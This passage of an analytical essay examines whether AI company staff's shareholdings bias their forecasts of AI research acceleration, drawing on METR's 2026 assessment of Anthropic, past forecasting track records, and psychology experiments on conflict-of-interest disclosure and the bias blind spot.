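Anthropic also counts the code its staff merge, a measure that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. It reported that they merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used that figure to estimate how much AI coding tools had raised a researcher's total output, assuming that each line was as good and as concise as before. In every economic model he tried, output had more than doubled. For example, if research depends equally on code and on everything else, and researchers do as much of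 everything else as before, eight times the code gives √8, or about 2.8, times the research. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with him.

The assumption about quality is doubtful. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes data from 22,000 developers in which individual gains from AI persisted until May 2026, while bugs per developer and time spent reviewing code grew several times faster than the gains. Anthropic's engineers may handle these problems better than most, but if they also spend more time reviewing and repairing code, the true figure is lower than their code output suggests.

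### How much faster the models improve

Staff can also overestimate acceleration, but outsiders can check their estimates against test scores. METR tried to do this at Anthropic. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic had invited METR's researchers in while preparing for its stock market listing. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined internal data on test scores, computing power and staff numbers, and held about 15 interviews. They did not try the unreleased models.

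According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities work, before METR had reached any conclusion about it. One member of METR's team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict of interest reviewed that member's work. Anthropic removed so much of the evidence that readers have to judge the result mainly by what METR could publish.

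That part relies on an index that combines many benchmark results into one score for each model. The research group Epoch AI designed the original, and Anthropic has its own version. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 until then. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but it accounts only for uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of the test tasks is distributed, its estimates ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Most of these versions of the analysis fitted the data about equally well.

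The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. METR said Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores suggested, in which case some of the apparent acceleration isn't real. Or, it said, other companies may tune their models for benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case the lower figure may be the misleading one. Most of METR's team settled on "about twice as fast" after also considering the evidence that Anthropic removed, but said they would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

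If models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before and AI was responsible for 80% of the acceleration, as METR guessed, AI would account for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and would by itself have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. If models were improving only 1.4 times as fast, the same share gives about 1.3. Greenblatt's forecast of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year looks far too low on the first estimate and nearly right on the second.

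Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed to the faster pace. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason. Critics outside the company have suggested other causes. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's running page of comments begun in 2024, points out that OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. AI agents were too weak at the time to have caused that. Anthropic had no such jump until late 2025, so it may have got the same benefit from reasoning models a year later.

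METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used to train the models. But researchers also need chips to test their ideas, and Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks that having more of them probably helped. He had largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier article but became less comfortable with them over the following weeks.

Even so, Anthropic's published estimates of acceleration had not been higher than METR's. In August the company said it was below 2. In late September, as Mowshowitz notes, it published an estimate of at least 1.5 alongside its model Claude Opus 5.5. After METR's assessment appeared, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, wrote that AI was speeding up its research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much". There is no sign that insiders inflated these estimates, although the safety threshold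 at 2 gave them a reason to keep them low.

Several outsiders had expected less. Tom Davidson, who studies AI self-improvement at the research group Forethought, wrote in *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) that AI was speeding up research much more than he had realised or expected. Cotra thought the result pointed to earlier dates than most outside researchers' projections, including *AI 2027*. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects the reactions of forecasters who had moved their dates, such as the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz also found many who remained sceptical.

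Much of the outsiders' error probably came from missing information. Mowshowitz grants that someone who looked only at public models could reasonably have seen one sudden improvement and otherwise no change in pace. The acceleration became clear when METR added models that Anthropic had never released. Insiders had already seen those models' results, so they could have been right to expect faster progress even if they also wanted it.

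### Whether the staff's 12 is absurd

METR's result also provides a check on the figure of 12 that Anthropic's employees reported in October. Cotra works backwards from the acceleration to the uplift needed to produce it. Models improve partly because companies train them with more computing power and partly because researchers find better methods. Suppose each contributes half of the usual progress, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate. For total progress to double, methods must then improve three times as fast, because the average of 1 and 3 is 2. Cotra puts the required uplift at perhaps 2.5 to 3, and uses 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.

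Researchers also need computing power to test new methods, and working faster doesn't speed up those tests. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter about equally, using a standard economic formula in which output is the square root of labour times the square root of experiments. With no more chips, researchers would then have to do four times as much work to find better methods twice as fast, and nine times as much to find them three times as fast. New ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, so Cotra raises the estimate from between 4 and 9 to about 10.

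This is surprisingly close to the staff's estimate of 12, and to the 8 left after correcting it for the error in the 2025 trial. But the result depends heavily on the starting acceleration. If models are improving only 1.4 times as fast, methods need to improve 1.8 times as fast, and researchers need to do only 1.8², or about 3.2, times as much work before the final adjustment. The staff's estimate would then look very inflated. If extra chips for experiments also helped, as Tadepalli suspects, the required uplift would be even lower.

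The same 12 can therefore be roughly right if one starts with 1.9, or nearly four times too high if one starts with 1.4. METR could not settle which to use with the data it published, so readers could choose the figure that suited their view of the staff and still defend the choice.

### A company that found no speed-up

Google DeepMind reported a very different result in October 2026. According to the news site Decrypt, it found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Scores on its internal index had risen at a steady rate, and a person still had to guide or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment in its organisation.

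DeepMind's staff also work for a company that would gain from being close to self-improvement, so this report counts against the view that such companies always reach the conclusions investors want. But they may have less to gain than Anthropic's staff, because Google earns most of its money from advertising and had no upcoming initial public offering.

DeepMind's message changed within weeks. At the end of November the *Financial Times* published an interview with Koray Kavukcuoglu, the laboratory's new head. An Arabic edition ran Morris's article (2026) under a headline that translates as "DeepMind: our AI models are developing themselves". The News International reported that Kavukcuoglu called self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains.

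The two statements could both be true. If new ideas are getting harder to find, a company might need more and more help from AI to keep improving at its old rate. AI would then be a major factor in its gains even though progress wasn't speeding up. Kavukcuoglu may also have been describing newer models than the October report covered. Or he may have given a journalist a more hopeful account than his researchers drew from their data. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without the data, and no outside evaluator has published an assessment of DeepMind like METR's of Anthropic.

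### Forecasts that have come due

Company leaders' forecasts with deadlines have had mixed results. In March 2025 Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within a year. He didn't specify whose code he meant, but for the world's programmers as a whole, the forecast was far too early. In February 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Code produced about 4% of code submissions on GitHub, the main site where programmers store and share code. That figure excludes other AI tools and any AI-written code that people submitted under their own names, but the true share was surely far below 90%.

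In October 2025 Amodei said that his forecast of 90% had come true inside Anthropic and some companies it worked with. But Anthropic's figure in June 2026, fifteen months after the forecast, was "more than 80%" of merged code, which suggests that even Anthropic had not clearly reached 90%. Different ways of counting may explain some of the difference. Amodei was right about the direction and that the change would come sooner than most programmers expected, but his dates were too early by at least a factor of two.

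An older forecast of his has held up better. In August 2023 he said that within two or three years a model might seem, over an hour's conversation, much like a well-educated person. Few people who used the leading models of 2026 would dispute that this came true. But the older forecast was also easier to get right, because it described a general impression rather than a specific percentage.

His most important forecast cannot be judged yet. In March 2025 Anthropic told the American government that it expected powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027, meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most fields. AI has since proved theorems that had defeated leading mathematicians, which makes the forecast look less far-fetched than it did to many people then, though mathematics is only one field. METR reported in November that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions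 to the most important parts of model training without human help, although Anthropic's researchers had seen "signs of life" that suggested it soon might.

In October 2025, Sam Altman said OpenAI aimed to have an automated research assistant at the level of an intern by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by March 2028. September 2026 has passed, but he gave no test for whether the company had succeeded. The first goal has arguably been met if it means a system that can program and run experiments under supervision, but a system that can be trusted alone with a month-long project would be a much higher bar. Altman also said the company might totally fail to reach these targets, and someone can honestly set a target that they think they have only a 40% chance of reaching.

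Elon Musk, who owns a rival AI company, did worse. In April 2024 he said that AI would be smarter than the smartest human, probably by the end of 2025 and within two years at most, but it was not. Musk has made overoptimistic forecasts about many technologies, so it is hard to say how much his stake in AI influenced this one.

Outsiders' estimates have often run low. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked two groups how likely AI was to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, gave it 2.3%, and specialists in AI gave it 8.6%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Both estimates were much too low, but the specialists, who knew the technology better and probably had more invested in it, were less wrong.

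Cotra made a similar mistake over a much shorter period. METR rates models by their time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes about half the time. In January 2026 the best measured horizon on software tasks was about five hours. Cotra forecast that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with only a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that a model released in February had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and revises her guess for December to over 100 hours. The February estimate was very uncertain, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours, because METR was running out of sufficiently hard tasks. But of the 19 tasks that took people more than eight hours, the model had solved 14 at least some of the time.

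Outsiders sometimes overestimate progress. Before the summer of 2025, Greenblatt had found some arguments for very fast progress fairly compelling, and thought models might reach an eight-hour horizon by August. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025), he acknowledged that this had not happened. Horizons had been doubling about every 135 days that year, not dramatically faster than in 2024, when they doubled about every 185 days.

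A survey at the start of 2025 asked a few hundred people to predict the year's AI progress. Epoch AI reviewed the results and found that the typical forecast was fairly close on benchmark scores but was only about half of what the leading AI companies earned in revenue. At least for that year, the companies were a better guide for investors than the forecasters were.

The score can also depend on when someone checks it, so a forecast that first looks too optimistic can later look too cautious. When the *AI 2027* team graded their scenario in early 2026, they found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace they predicted. Nine months later, Mowshowitz thought that METR's result put Anthropic several months ahead of the scenario's schedule.

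### The same question for insiders and outsiders

People inside the companies seem to have overestimated their own uplift, as Anthropic has admitted of its March survey, and Amodei's forecast of when AI would write nearly all code was too early. Outsiders often underestimated what models would soon be able to do, and many underestimated acceleration. This is roughly what one would expect if insiders were somewhat too hopeful and outsiders knew too little. But the forecasts are not a fair sample, because journalists remember company leaders' boldest statements and researchers admit errors in print when they think the errors are interesting.

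These people also answered different questions. To test whether working at an AI company inflates estimates, researchers need to ask insiders and outsiders the same question at the same time, then compare both sets of answers with what actually happens.

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began a panel that regularly puts the same questions about AI to computer scientists, economists, policy specialists, people who work in the AI industry and superforecasters. Its early results showed no systematic difference between the industry group and the other experts. Superforecasters mostly agreed with these experts, but tended to expect slower progress when they disagreed. However, the typical expert expected much slower progress than the leaders of the top AI companies had publicly predicted.

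If working in the industry were enough to inflate forecasts, the industry group's forecasts should have been higher than the other groups'. But the group mixed employees of the leading companies with people from elsewhere in the industry, so its results could hide a bias among those with the most valuable shares. The contrast with company leaders could be due to the leaders' larger stakes, fundraising, better information or selection effects. The leaders also gave their views in interviews and essays, whereas the panel's members filled in a form that asked for probabilities.

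METR would like companies to give its survey to their own staff, so that everyone answers the same questions about speed and value. It also suggests asking managers or people who study productivity, who may judge uplift better than the tools' users, and surveying the same people again later. Repeat surveys would show whether the uplift people expect in a year matches what they report then. METR's respondents, for example, put their uplift in value at 2 in March 2026 and expected 2.5 by March 2027.

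A survey like that would still only compare one set of opinions with another. To detect bias, someone would also have to measure the tools' actual effects, and METR's second trial shows how hard this has become. METR suggests shorter, more intensive experiments with better pay, so that people agree to work without AI for a few days. An AI company could run such an experiment on its own engineers, though it would lose some of their output during that time.

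In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposed to track how much of its AI research is done by AI, and said it planned to place evaluators from several outside organisations inside the company. Those evaluators could record employees' forecasts of each measure a year ahead, along with how many shares each employee held, and ask outsiders who had seen the same data for their own forecasts. They could then test whether the people with the most to gain also made the least accurate forecasts.

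## Whether disclosing or giving up the interest helps

Before giving the journalist her forecast of "around 2028", the researcher could mention that she owns shares in her company. Many professions would expect her to. Medical journals ask authors to say who funded their work, and American business channels require stock analysts to declare their interests on air. AI researchers have been slower to adopt this practice. *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (Hagendorff and Meding, 2020) reports a search of 10,772 papers from three leading conferences held between 2015 and 2019. Between 15% and 20% of the papers by purely academic authors mentioned a technology company in their acknowledgements, but only three of all the papers searched contained an explicit conflict-of-interest statement.

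Disclosure should help because listeners who know about a forecaster's shares can discount the forecast, and forecasters who know they will have to disclose their shares may try harder to be fair or decide not to own any. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, a doctoral dissertation, Cain points out that discounting protects listeners only if they can judge how much the interest has affected the advice and correct for it. Disclosure must also not make the advice worse.

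### The jars of coins

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested disclosure on 147 students, who were either estimators or advisers. Estimators saw each of six jars of coins for about ten seconds from about three feet away and guessed its value. Advisers could examine each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Each adviser wrote down a suggested value, which an estimator read before guessing.

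Estimators earned up to $5 for an accurate guess. In one group, advisers earned the same amount as their estimator, so both wanted the guess to be right. In the other two groups, advisers earned more the further the guess exceeded the true value, up to $5.50 for a guess more than $5 too high. Advisers in one of these two groups had to disclose the conflict in a note in large type under their suggestion. All advisers also gave their own best estimate separately and could earn up to $2 for its accuracy.

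The jars held $18.16 on average. The table gives averages for each group.

| | No conflict | Conflict not disclosed | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's own estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
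| Adviser's earnings per round | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

When advisers had to disclose their conflict, they raised their advice by another $4. Estimators discounted the advice by about $2.50 more, which was too little to offset the increase. Estimators made larger errors and earned less, while advisers earned more, although both differences in earnings narrowly missed statistical significance.

Estimators who knew about the conflict guessed $18.14 on average, almost exactly the true figure. This was luck, because most people guessed too low, including advisers with no conflict, and inflated advice pushed the average towards the truth. Individual guesses still missed by more, some too high and others too low.

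Cain describes a second experiment designed to avoid this problem, in which 261 people estimated the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. The estimators had detailed information about each house and kept the same adviser throughout. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers with no conflict suggested about $204,000, those with an undisclosed conflict suggested $236,000, and those with a disclosed conflict suggested $255,000. Estimators discounted the advice more this time, but still not enough.

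People seem to find it hard to ignore a number once they have heard it. In another of Cain's experiments, 112 students answered questions such as how many people live in the United States after seeing a figure 50% too high or too low. Their answers moved towards that figure. Warning them that it came from someone who wanted a high or low answer made no significant difference. A reader who sees a shareholder's forecast of 2028 may likewise adjust it by only a year or two, even if a fair correction would be five.

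### Which effects could reach a sincere forecaster

Cain and colleagues proposed two reasons why disclosure made the advice worse. Advisers may have expected estimators to discount what they said, and exaggerated to make up for it. Disclosure may also have given advisers a moral licence, so that those who would normally hold back for the estimators' sake felt free to exaggerate once the estimators had been warned.

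A sincere forecaster can't exaggerate to offset readers' discounting of her forecast, because that would mean saying more than she believes. But moral licence could still affect her. After declaring her shares, she might feel she had done her duty and not bother to show her forecast to a sceptical colleague. She would still believe the date she gave, but she would have taken less care over it.

The jar experiment provides a little evidence about this, because advisers had a reason to make their own estimates accurate. Disclosure raised their advice by $4 but their own estimates by only 16 cents, which could easily be chance. So the advisers didn't believe nearly all of the inflation that disclosure added to their advice. The best-known evidence that disclosure backfires is therefore mostly about exaggeration, and the effect may be much smaller for a forecaster who says what she thinks.

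Experiments that favour disclosure have a similar weakness. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) reviews several in which disclosure reduced bias because advisers could build a reputation or listeners could punish them. Many of these advisers knew the range containing the true value and gave figures outside it, so listeners could later tell that they had lied. Nobody could show that the researcher was lying when she said 2028, and she wasn't. Cain and Banker think disclosure works much less well in cases like hers, where a well-meaning person gives an uncertain judgement that suits her.

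### Advice that people distrust but follow

Disclosure can also make listeners more likely to choose what benefits the adviser. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain recruited 240 members of the public in Pittsburgh, half as advisers and half as choosers. Each chooser picked one of two dice to roll for prizes. Almost everyone preferred the prizes for die A, but some advisers would get a roll of their own only if the chooser picked die B. When these advisers didn't disclose this interest, 42% of choosers picked B, compared with 76% when they did.

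Choosers trusted the advice less after the disclosure, but they also felt more uncomfortable rejecting it because they now knew the adviser would miss out on a prize if they did. The disclosure therefore worked rather like a request for a favour. The same researchers later had a man offer ferry passengers a choice between $5 and a lottery ticket worth less on average. The ticket was chosen by 8% of passengers when he gave no advice, 20% when he recommended it, and 42% when he also said he would get a bonus if they took it.

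This pressure fell when the people choosing learned about the interest from someone other than the adviser, or could change their minds after the adviser had left. Someone who reads a forecast online probably feels little of it. An official who hears the forecast in person from the head of an AI company may feel more, and might do better to learn about that person's shares from a briefing paper beforehand.

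Disclosure can even make a speaker seem more trustworthy. *Disclosures About Disclosures* (Taha and Petrocelli, 2015) suggests that listeners may take it as a sign of honesty, and reports that people discounted advice more when the adviser added that the law required the disclosure. Disclosure can also be a sign of expertise. In a randomised experiment, about 450 men watched a video of a surgeon explaining treatments for prostate cancer. When the surgeon admitted to being biased towards surgery, 74% chose surgery, compared with 65% otherwise. An AI researcher who says "I work at Anthropic, so I may be biased" also reminds her audience that she has seen models they haven't, which is a good reason to listen to her but could cancel out the warning.

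Other researchers have found that disclosure does very little. In *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps*, advisers gave deceptive advice equally often with and without disclosure, and listeners were equally mistrustful. The advisers also didn't find deception more acceptable after disclosing their interest, which is evidence against moral licence. A later experiment on financial advice also found no moral licence or extra exaggeration, though disclosure hurt the adviser rather than the client.

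*Patient responses to physician disclosures of industry conflicts of interest* (Rose, Sah and Robertson, 2021) tested disclosure outside the laboratory, with 1,903 hospital patients. Before their appointments, some received a letter about payments their doctor had taken from industry. Many of them remembered the information, but they trusted their doctors as much as the other patients did and were no more likely to miss the appointment. They may not have known how much the payments mattered, or may not have wanted to look for another doctor while they were ill.

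Disclosure can also lead listeners to discount advice too much. In *Conflict of Interest Disclosure With High-Quality Advice*, Sah and Feiler (2020) described a "disclosure penalty" for advisers who give good advice despite a conflict of interest and have to declare the conflict.

Comparing two opinions seems to help people more than being warned that one may be biased. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) found that people discounted biased advice better when they saw it next to unbiased advice. Robertson (2011) similarly concluded that having an unbiased adviser mattered most to how well laypeople did. Unbiased advisers are hard to find for AI forecasts.

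### When people can turn the interest down

Most experiments in which disclosure looked useless gave advisers a conflict of interest they couldn't refuse. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers choose whether to have one. Advisers knew how many dots in a large grid were filled in, while the people they advised saw only a small corner of it. An adviser could choose to be paid $5 if the other person's estimate was accurate, or $10 if it was at least 100 dots too high.

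When advisers could keep their choice secret, 63% took the deal that rewarded a high estimate, compared with 33% when they had to disclose it. With mandatory disclosure, the average advice was 8 dots too high instead of 62, and more estimates were accurate. Most of the advisers who turned down the conflict of interest gave ethical reasons. In a further experiment, advisers who could choose whether to disclose also avoided the conflict more often than those who couldn't disclose it. Their listeners would learn if they chose to say nothing, so silence would have looked suspicious.

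These advisers knew the right answer, so those who gave biased advice did so deliberately. But a sincere person also has to decide whether to accept an interest, and she can do so before it affects her judgement. If AI researchers knew when they took a job that every paper and interview would mention their shares, some might ask for cash instead. They would give up far more than $10, though, and most of their colleagues own shares too, so the disclosure might not embarrass them much.

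Laws that make drug companies' payments to doctors public have had mixed effects. According to *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, a Massachusetts law reduced prescriptions of several kinds of drug. A federal law had little effect on average payments but led companies to pay larger sums to fewer doctors. Disclosure may put off people with a small interest, while those with a large one decide the money is worth the embarrassment.

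### Disclosures by people who forecast AI

Holden Karnofsky, who used to run the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, has repeatedly told readers that he is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. When he announced in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* that he was joining a think tank to work on AI risk, a reader guessed that he might be among the ten people who would lose the most money if AI development paused, and asked whether he was doing anything about it.

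Karnofsky replied that his wife didn't plan to sell all her shares. He said it was her decision, and that the shares came with voting rights that affected how the company was run. He also thought selling would make little difference, because he couldn't claim to be impartial while married to the company's president. He added that he would pause AI development worldwide if it were up to him, and that nearly everything he advocated would lower the value of the shares if it had any effect. But he didn't expect this to reassure everyone, and said people would have to decide how to weigh his conflict of interest.

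This disclosure is about as full as one can be. Listeners know what the interest is and which policies it would favour, but they still don't know whether his marriage has affected his estimates, which is the hardest part to judge.

Jacob Coxon faced questions at Stanford in November 2026 about keeping his OpenAI shares. He campaigns for a ban on recursive self-improvement, which would probably make the shares less valuable, so he is arguing against his own interest. But he also says that AI will soon be superhuman, and an OpenAI shareholder would like investors to believe that. His shares therefore make his call for a ban more credible and his forecast slightly less so. A listener who hears only that he "has a conflict of interest" might discount both.

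Incomplete disclosures can be nearly useless. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) criticised an article in which 17 researchers argued that governments should demand strong evidence of a risk before committing to far-reaching AI policies. Five of the 17 had ties to companies that the article didn't mention. One was a vice-president at Meta, and the others had co-founded technology companies such as Databricks and World Labs. In October 2024 a note was added to the article that several authors had "unlisted affiliations", but it didn't identify the authors or the companies. Readers could tell that some authors had undisclosed ties, but not whose views to discount or in which direction.

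The missing information doesn't make the article's argument wrong. The other 12 authors reached the same conclusion, and Casper and colleagues identified no such ties for them. The evidence or their co-authors may have persuaded them, or they may have joined the project because they already agreed.

### What a disclosure leaves out

A forecaster who says only "I own shares in my company" might have $50,000 in shares and a large inheritance, or $5 million in shares and little else. Her disclosure would be more helpful if it included the fraction of her wealth at stake and whether she is free to sell. But Mayraz's model implies that listeners couldn't tell how biased she is even from an exact figure. A forecast she made before joining the company might be more useful to them.

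Disclosures also tend to leave out non-financial interests. Karnofsky's marriage is an exception, partly because it is easy to describe. A researcher is less likely to declare that most of her friends work at her company, or that she would feel she had wasted ten years if AI progress stalled. Some journals treat commitment to a cause as a conflict of interest. Sage, an academic publisher, retracted three articles about abortion, partly because several authors had undeclared ties to pro-life organisations. But an editor can check whether someone belongs to an organisation much more easily than how badly she wants its views to be right.

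### Refusing the shares

When Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic to work on Claude's character, he publicly discussed whether to refuse equity. A reader argued that someone in such a role should make sure he won't lose huge sums if he concludes that a model is unsafe. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real and that refusing the shares would do a lot to remove it, but he said the amount was too large to turn down casually. He said he could give much of it away, and that he also cared about his own security, being free to choose later work and being able to help his family. He decided to accept the shares for now and reconsider once he knew the job better.

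One person who replied argued for keeping the shares, because an employee who warns colleagues about a danger may be more persuasive if she can say that acting on the warning would cost her money too. The same person thought this applied only inside the company, because outsiders often can't tell which statements are good for business and would find someone without shares easier to believe.

Carlsmith also considered having companies pay all their staff in cash, or only the people who assess safety, while keeping those people's total pay as high as everyone else's. If safety staff simply gave up their shares, they would earn much less than colleagues who make models more capable, and some good researchers might choose the better-paid work.

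If a company lets its safety staff choose between shares and cash, those who expect slow progress have more reason to take cash. The staff without shares would then give later forecasts even if owning shares biased no one. Paying everyone in a certain job in cash would avoid some of this selection, though it would still affect who applied.

Someone who refuses shares still has a salary to lose. Carlsmith noted that a person paid only in cash may avoid annoying people who could fire her.

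### Selling or hedging them

Employees who have already accepted shares could sell them, but Anthropic's staff have to wait for their lockup to end, and OpenAI's need the company's permission, which it has sometimes given. Keegan's *OpenAI employees are cashing out their shares, dozens making $30 million each* reports that more than 600 current and former employees sold shares in one such sale. But Fortune's *I'm just stuck* (2026) describes a former OpenAI researcher who has been unable to sell $700,000 of equity that he considers overvalued.

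If bias is proportional to the stake, as in Mayraz's model, employees who sell half their shares would halve their bias. But they usually expect more shares to vest, and they may put the money from the sale into a fund that owns Nvidia and other companies whose value depends on AI. Carlsmith mentioned that he held other AI stocks before he joined Anthropic.

Selling her shares also might not undo the conclusions the researcher reached while she owned them. Cain cites research in which people learned that the evidence for one of their beliefs was false, but only partly returned to what they had thought before. Selling won't make her reread the pessimistic papers she skimmed. She could even acquire the opposite bias. If the price tripled after she sold, she might start hoping for slow progress because she had missed the gain.

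An employee who can't sell her shares might try to hedge by making another investment that gains value when they lose it. If her shares are worth $90 each, she could buy put options, which would give her the right to sell them at a fixed price, say $80. This would limit her loss to $10 a share plus the cost of the options. But she would still make money if the price rose, so she would have nearly as much reason as before to hope for fast progress.

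To remove that reason, she would have to give up the gain as well. She could do this by selling borrowed Anthropic shares, but companies often forbid staff to bet against them, and lockup agreements usually do too. She might instead bet $900,000 against a group of other AI companies. If the whole industry fell by 20%, she would lose $180,000 on her shares and gain about the same on the bet. If Anthropic alone fell, the bet wouldn't help. She would still want Anthropic to beat its rivals, but would have much less to gain from AI progress in general, which is the subject of her forecast.

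This hedge is expensive and risky. If AI shares doubled, she would owe $900,000 on the bet. Her own shares might have risen just as much, but she couldn't sell them to pay the debt until the lockup ended. Few employees are likely to take that risk to make a forecast more accurate.

Even an employee who managed to give up her whole financial stake would still work for the company, and working for one side was enough to bias the flat-fee agents in the experiment on selling a company. If she took the job to make AI safe, she would also still want to have been right to take it. One person who replied to Carlsmith suggested that people at AI companies should still refuse shares, and should also plan for the influence of colleagues who all believe the same thing.

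## Whether knowing about the bias helps

An AI researcher who keeps her shares might still hope to correct for their influence by watching her own thinking. Before she answers the journalist, she asks herself whether the money has affected her forecast. She remembers reading papers, running experiments and arguing with colleagues, but she can't remember ever thinking that an early date would make her rich, so she decides her forecast is fair.

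A forecaster who looks back over her reasoning for bias would remember much the same things whether or not it was biased. If she skimmed a pessimistic paper because she disliked its conclusion, she remembers only that the paper seemed weak. She is aware of the reasons that came to mind, but not of why those came to mind and others didn't, so motivated reasoning feels like ordinary thinking.

The psychologist Emily Pronin describes an experiment from the 1970s in which students watched an interview with an instructor who had a foreign accent. He behaved warmly in one version and coldly in the other. Students who saw the warm version found his accent more pleasant, but they didn't realise that his manner had influenced them. They even claimed the reverse, that his accent had affected how much they liked him.

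A bias can produce a feeling that people notice, but they may attribute the feeling to something else. Pronin and her colleagues asked students at a selective American university about a plan to mark down applicants from the Northeast. Students from that region tended to take their irritation at the plan as a sign that they might be biased. But when the experimenter mentioned that the questionnaire's purple paper had been annoying people, they rated themselves as less biased. An AI researcher annoyed by a pessimistic paper could likewise blame its author's tone instead of suspecting a bias.

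### The bias blind spot

People generally see bias in others' judgements more readily than in their own, a tendency called the bias blind spot. Pronin, Lin and Ross, in *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), asked 24 Stanford students about eight biases, such as letting self-interest affect one's view of the common good. On a scale from 1 to 9, the students rated the average American's susceptibility at 6.75 and their own at 5.31. Stanford students might justifiably think they reason better than average, so the researchers asked another class to compare themselves with their classmates. A smaller gap of 0.8 points remained.

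The second class made an exception for the planning fallacy, which they didn't claim to avoid better than their classmates did. Pronin and colleagues suggested that people notice this bias because they eventually miss the deadline. A researcher whose forecast runs to the end of 2028 won't get that reminder for years.

Telling people about a bias they had just shown didn't help much either. In another of their studies, 79 of 91 students rated themselves as better than the average Stanford student on traits such as objectivity and selfishness. They then read that 70% to 80% of people do this, and were asked how their ratings compared with an accurate outside measure. Only 24% of the 79 thought their ratings were too flattering, while 63% thought them accurate and 13% thought them too modest. Some of the 79 presumably were better than average. But if half of the 91 were, at least 33 of the 79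 had rated themselves too highly, and only 19 thought they had.

In *Valuing thoughts, ignoring behavior* (2007), Pronin and Matthew Kugler looked for the cause. They gave students a supposed test of social intelligence, told all of them that they had done badly, and recorded them thinking aloud about whether the test was any good. Observers saw each student's score and verdict on the test. The more harshly a student criticised the test, the more biased the observers thought she was. The students' ratings of their own bias were not clearly related to how harsh they had been. Only 3 of the 27 students said anything in the recordings that suggested they suspected themselves of bias, and observers who heard the recordings rated the students' bias much the same as observers who didn't.

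Judging bias from behaviour, as the observers did, can also mislead. The experimenters had made up the scores, so the students who called the test worthless were right. Likewise, a colleague might call an AI researcher biased because she finds fault with every pessimistic paper, when the papers really are bad. Her behaviour is still better evidence of bias than her memory of her motives. She could go through the last 20 papers she read and note whether she checked the methods of each. If she checked nine of the ten pessimistic papers and only two of the ten optimistic ones, she should check the methods of the other eight optimistic ones.

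Pronin and Kugler also found that the blind spot disappeared when students first read an article about how little people know of the causes of their own behaviour. These students no longer rated themselves as less biased than their classmates, but the experiment didn't test whether they became less biased.

Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich gave a reason to doubt that knowing about the bias helps in *Cognitive Sophistication Does Not Attenuate the Bias Blind Spot* (2012). They asked 482 students how prone they and other people were to several well-known reasoning errors, and tested the students for the same errors. Students with no blind spot, meaning they didn't rate themselves as less prone than others, made the errors about as often as everyone else. Students with higher cognitive ability had, if anything, a slightly larger blind spot.

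Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, found the same link with ability in two experiments with 1,057 people, though it was weak (a correlation of 0.20). They measured ability with a short intelligence test, whereas earlier researchers had relied on self-reported exam scores. In the second experiment, people with higher ability were less prone to three of the six biases tested, but no less prone to self-serving bias, the closest of the six to motivated reasoning. AI researchers' intelligence may therefore do little to protect them from motivated reasoning.

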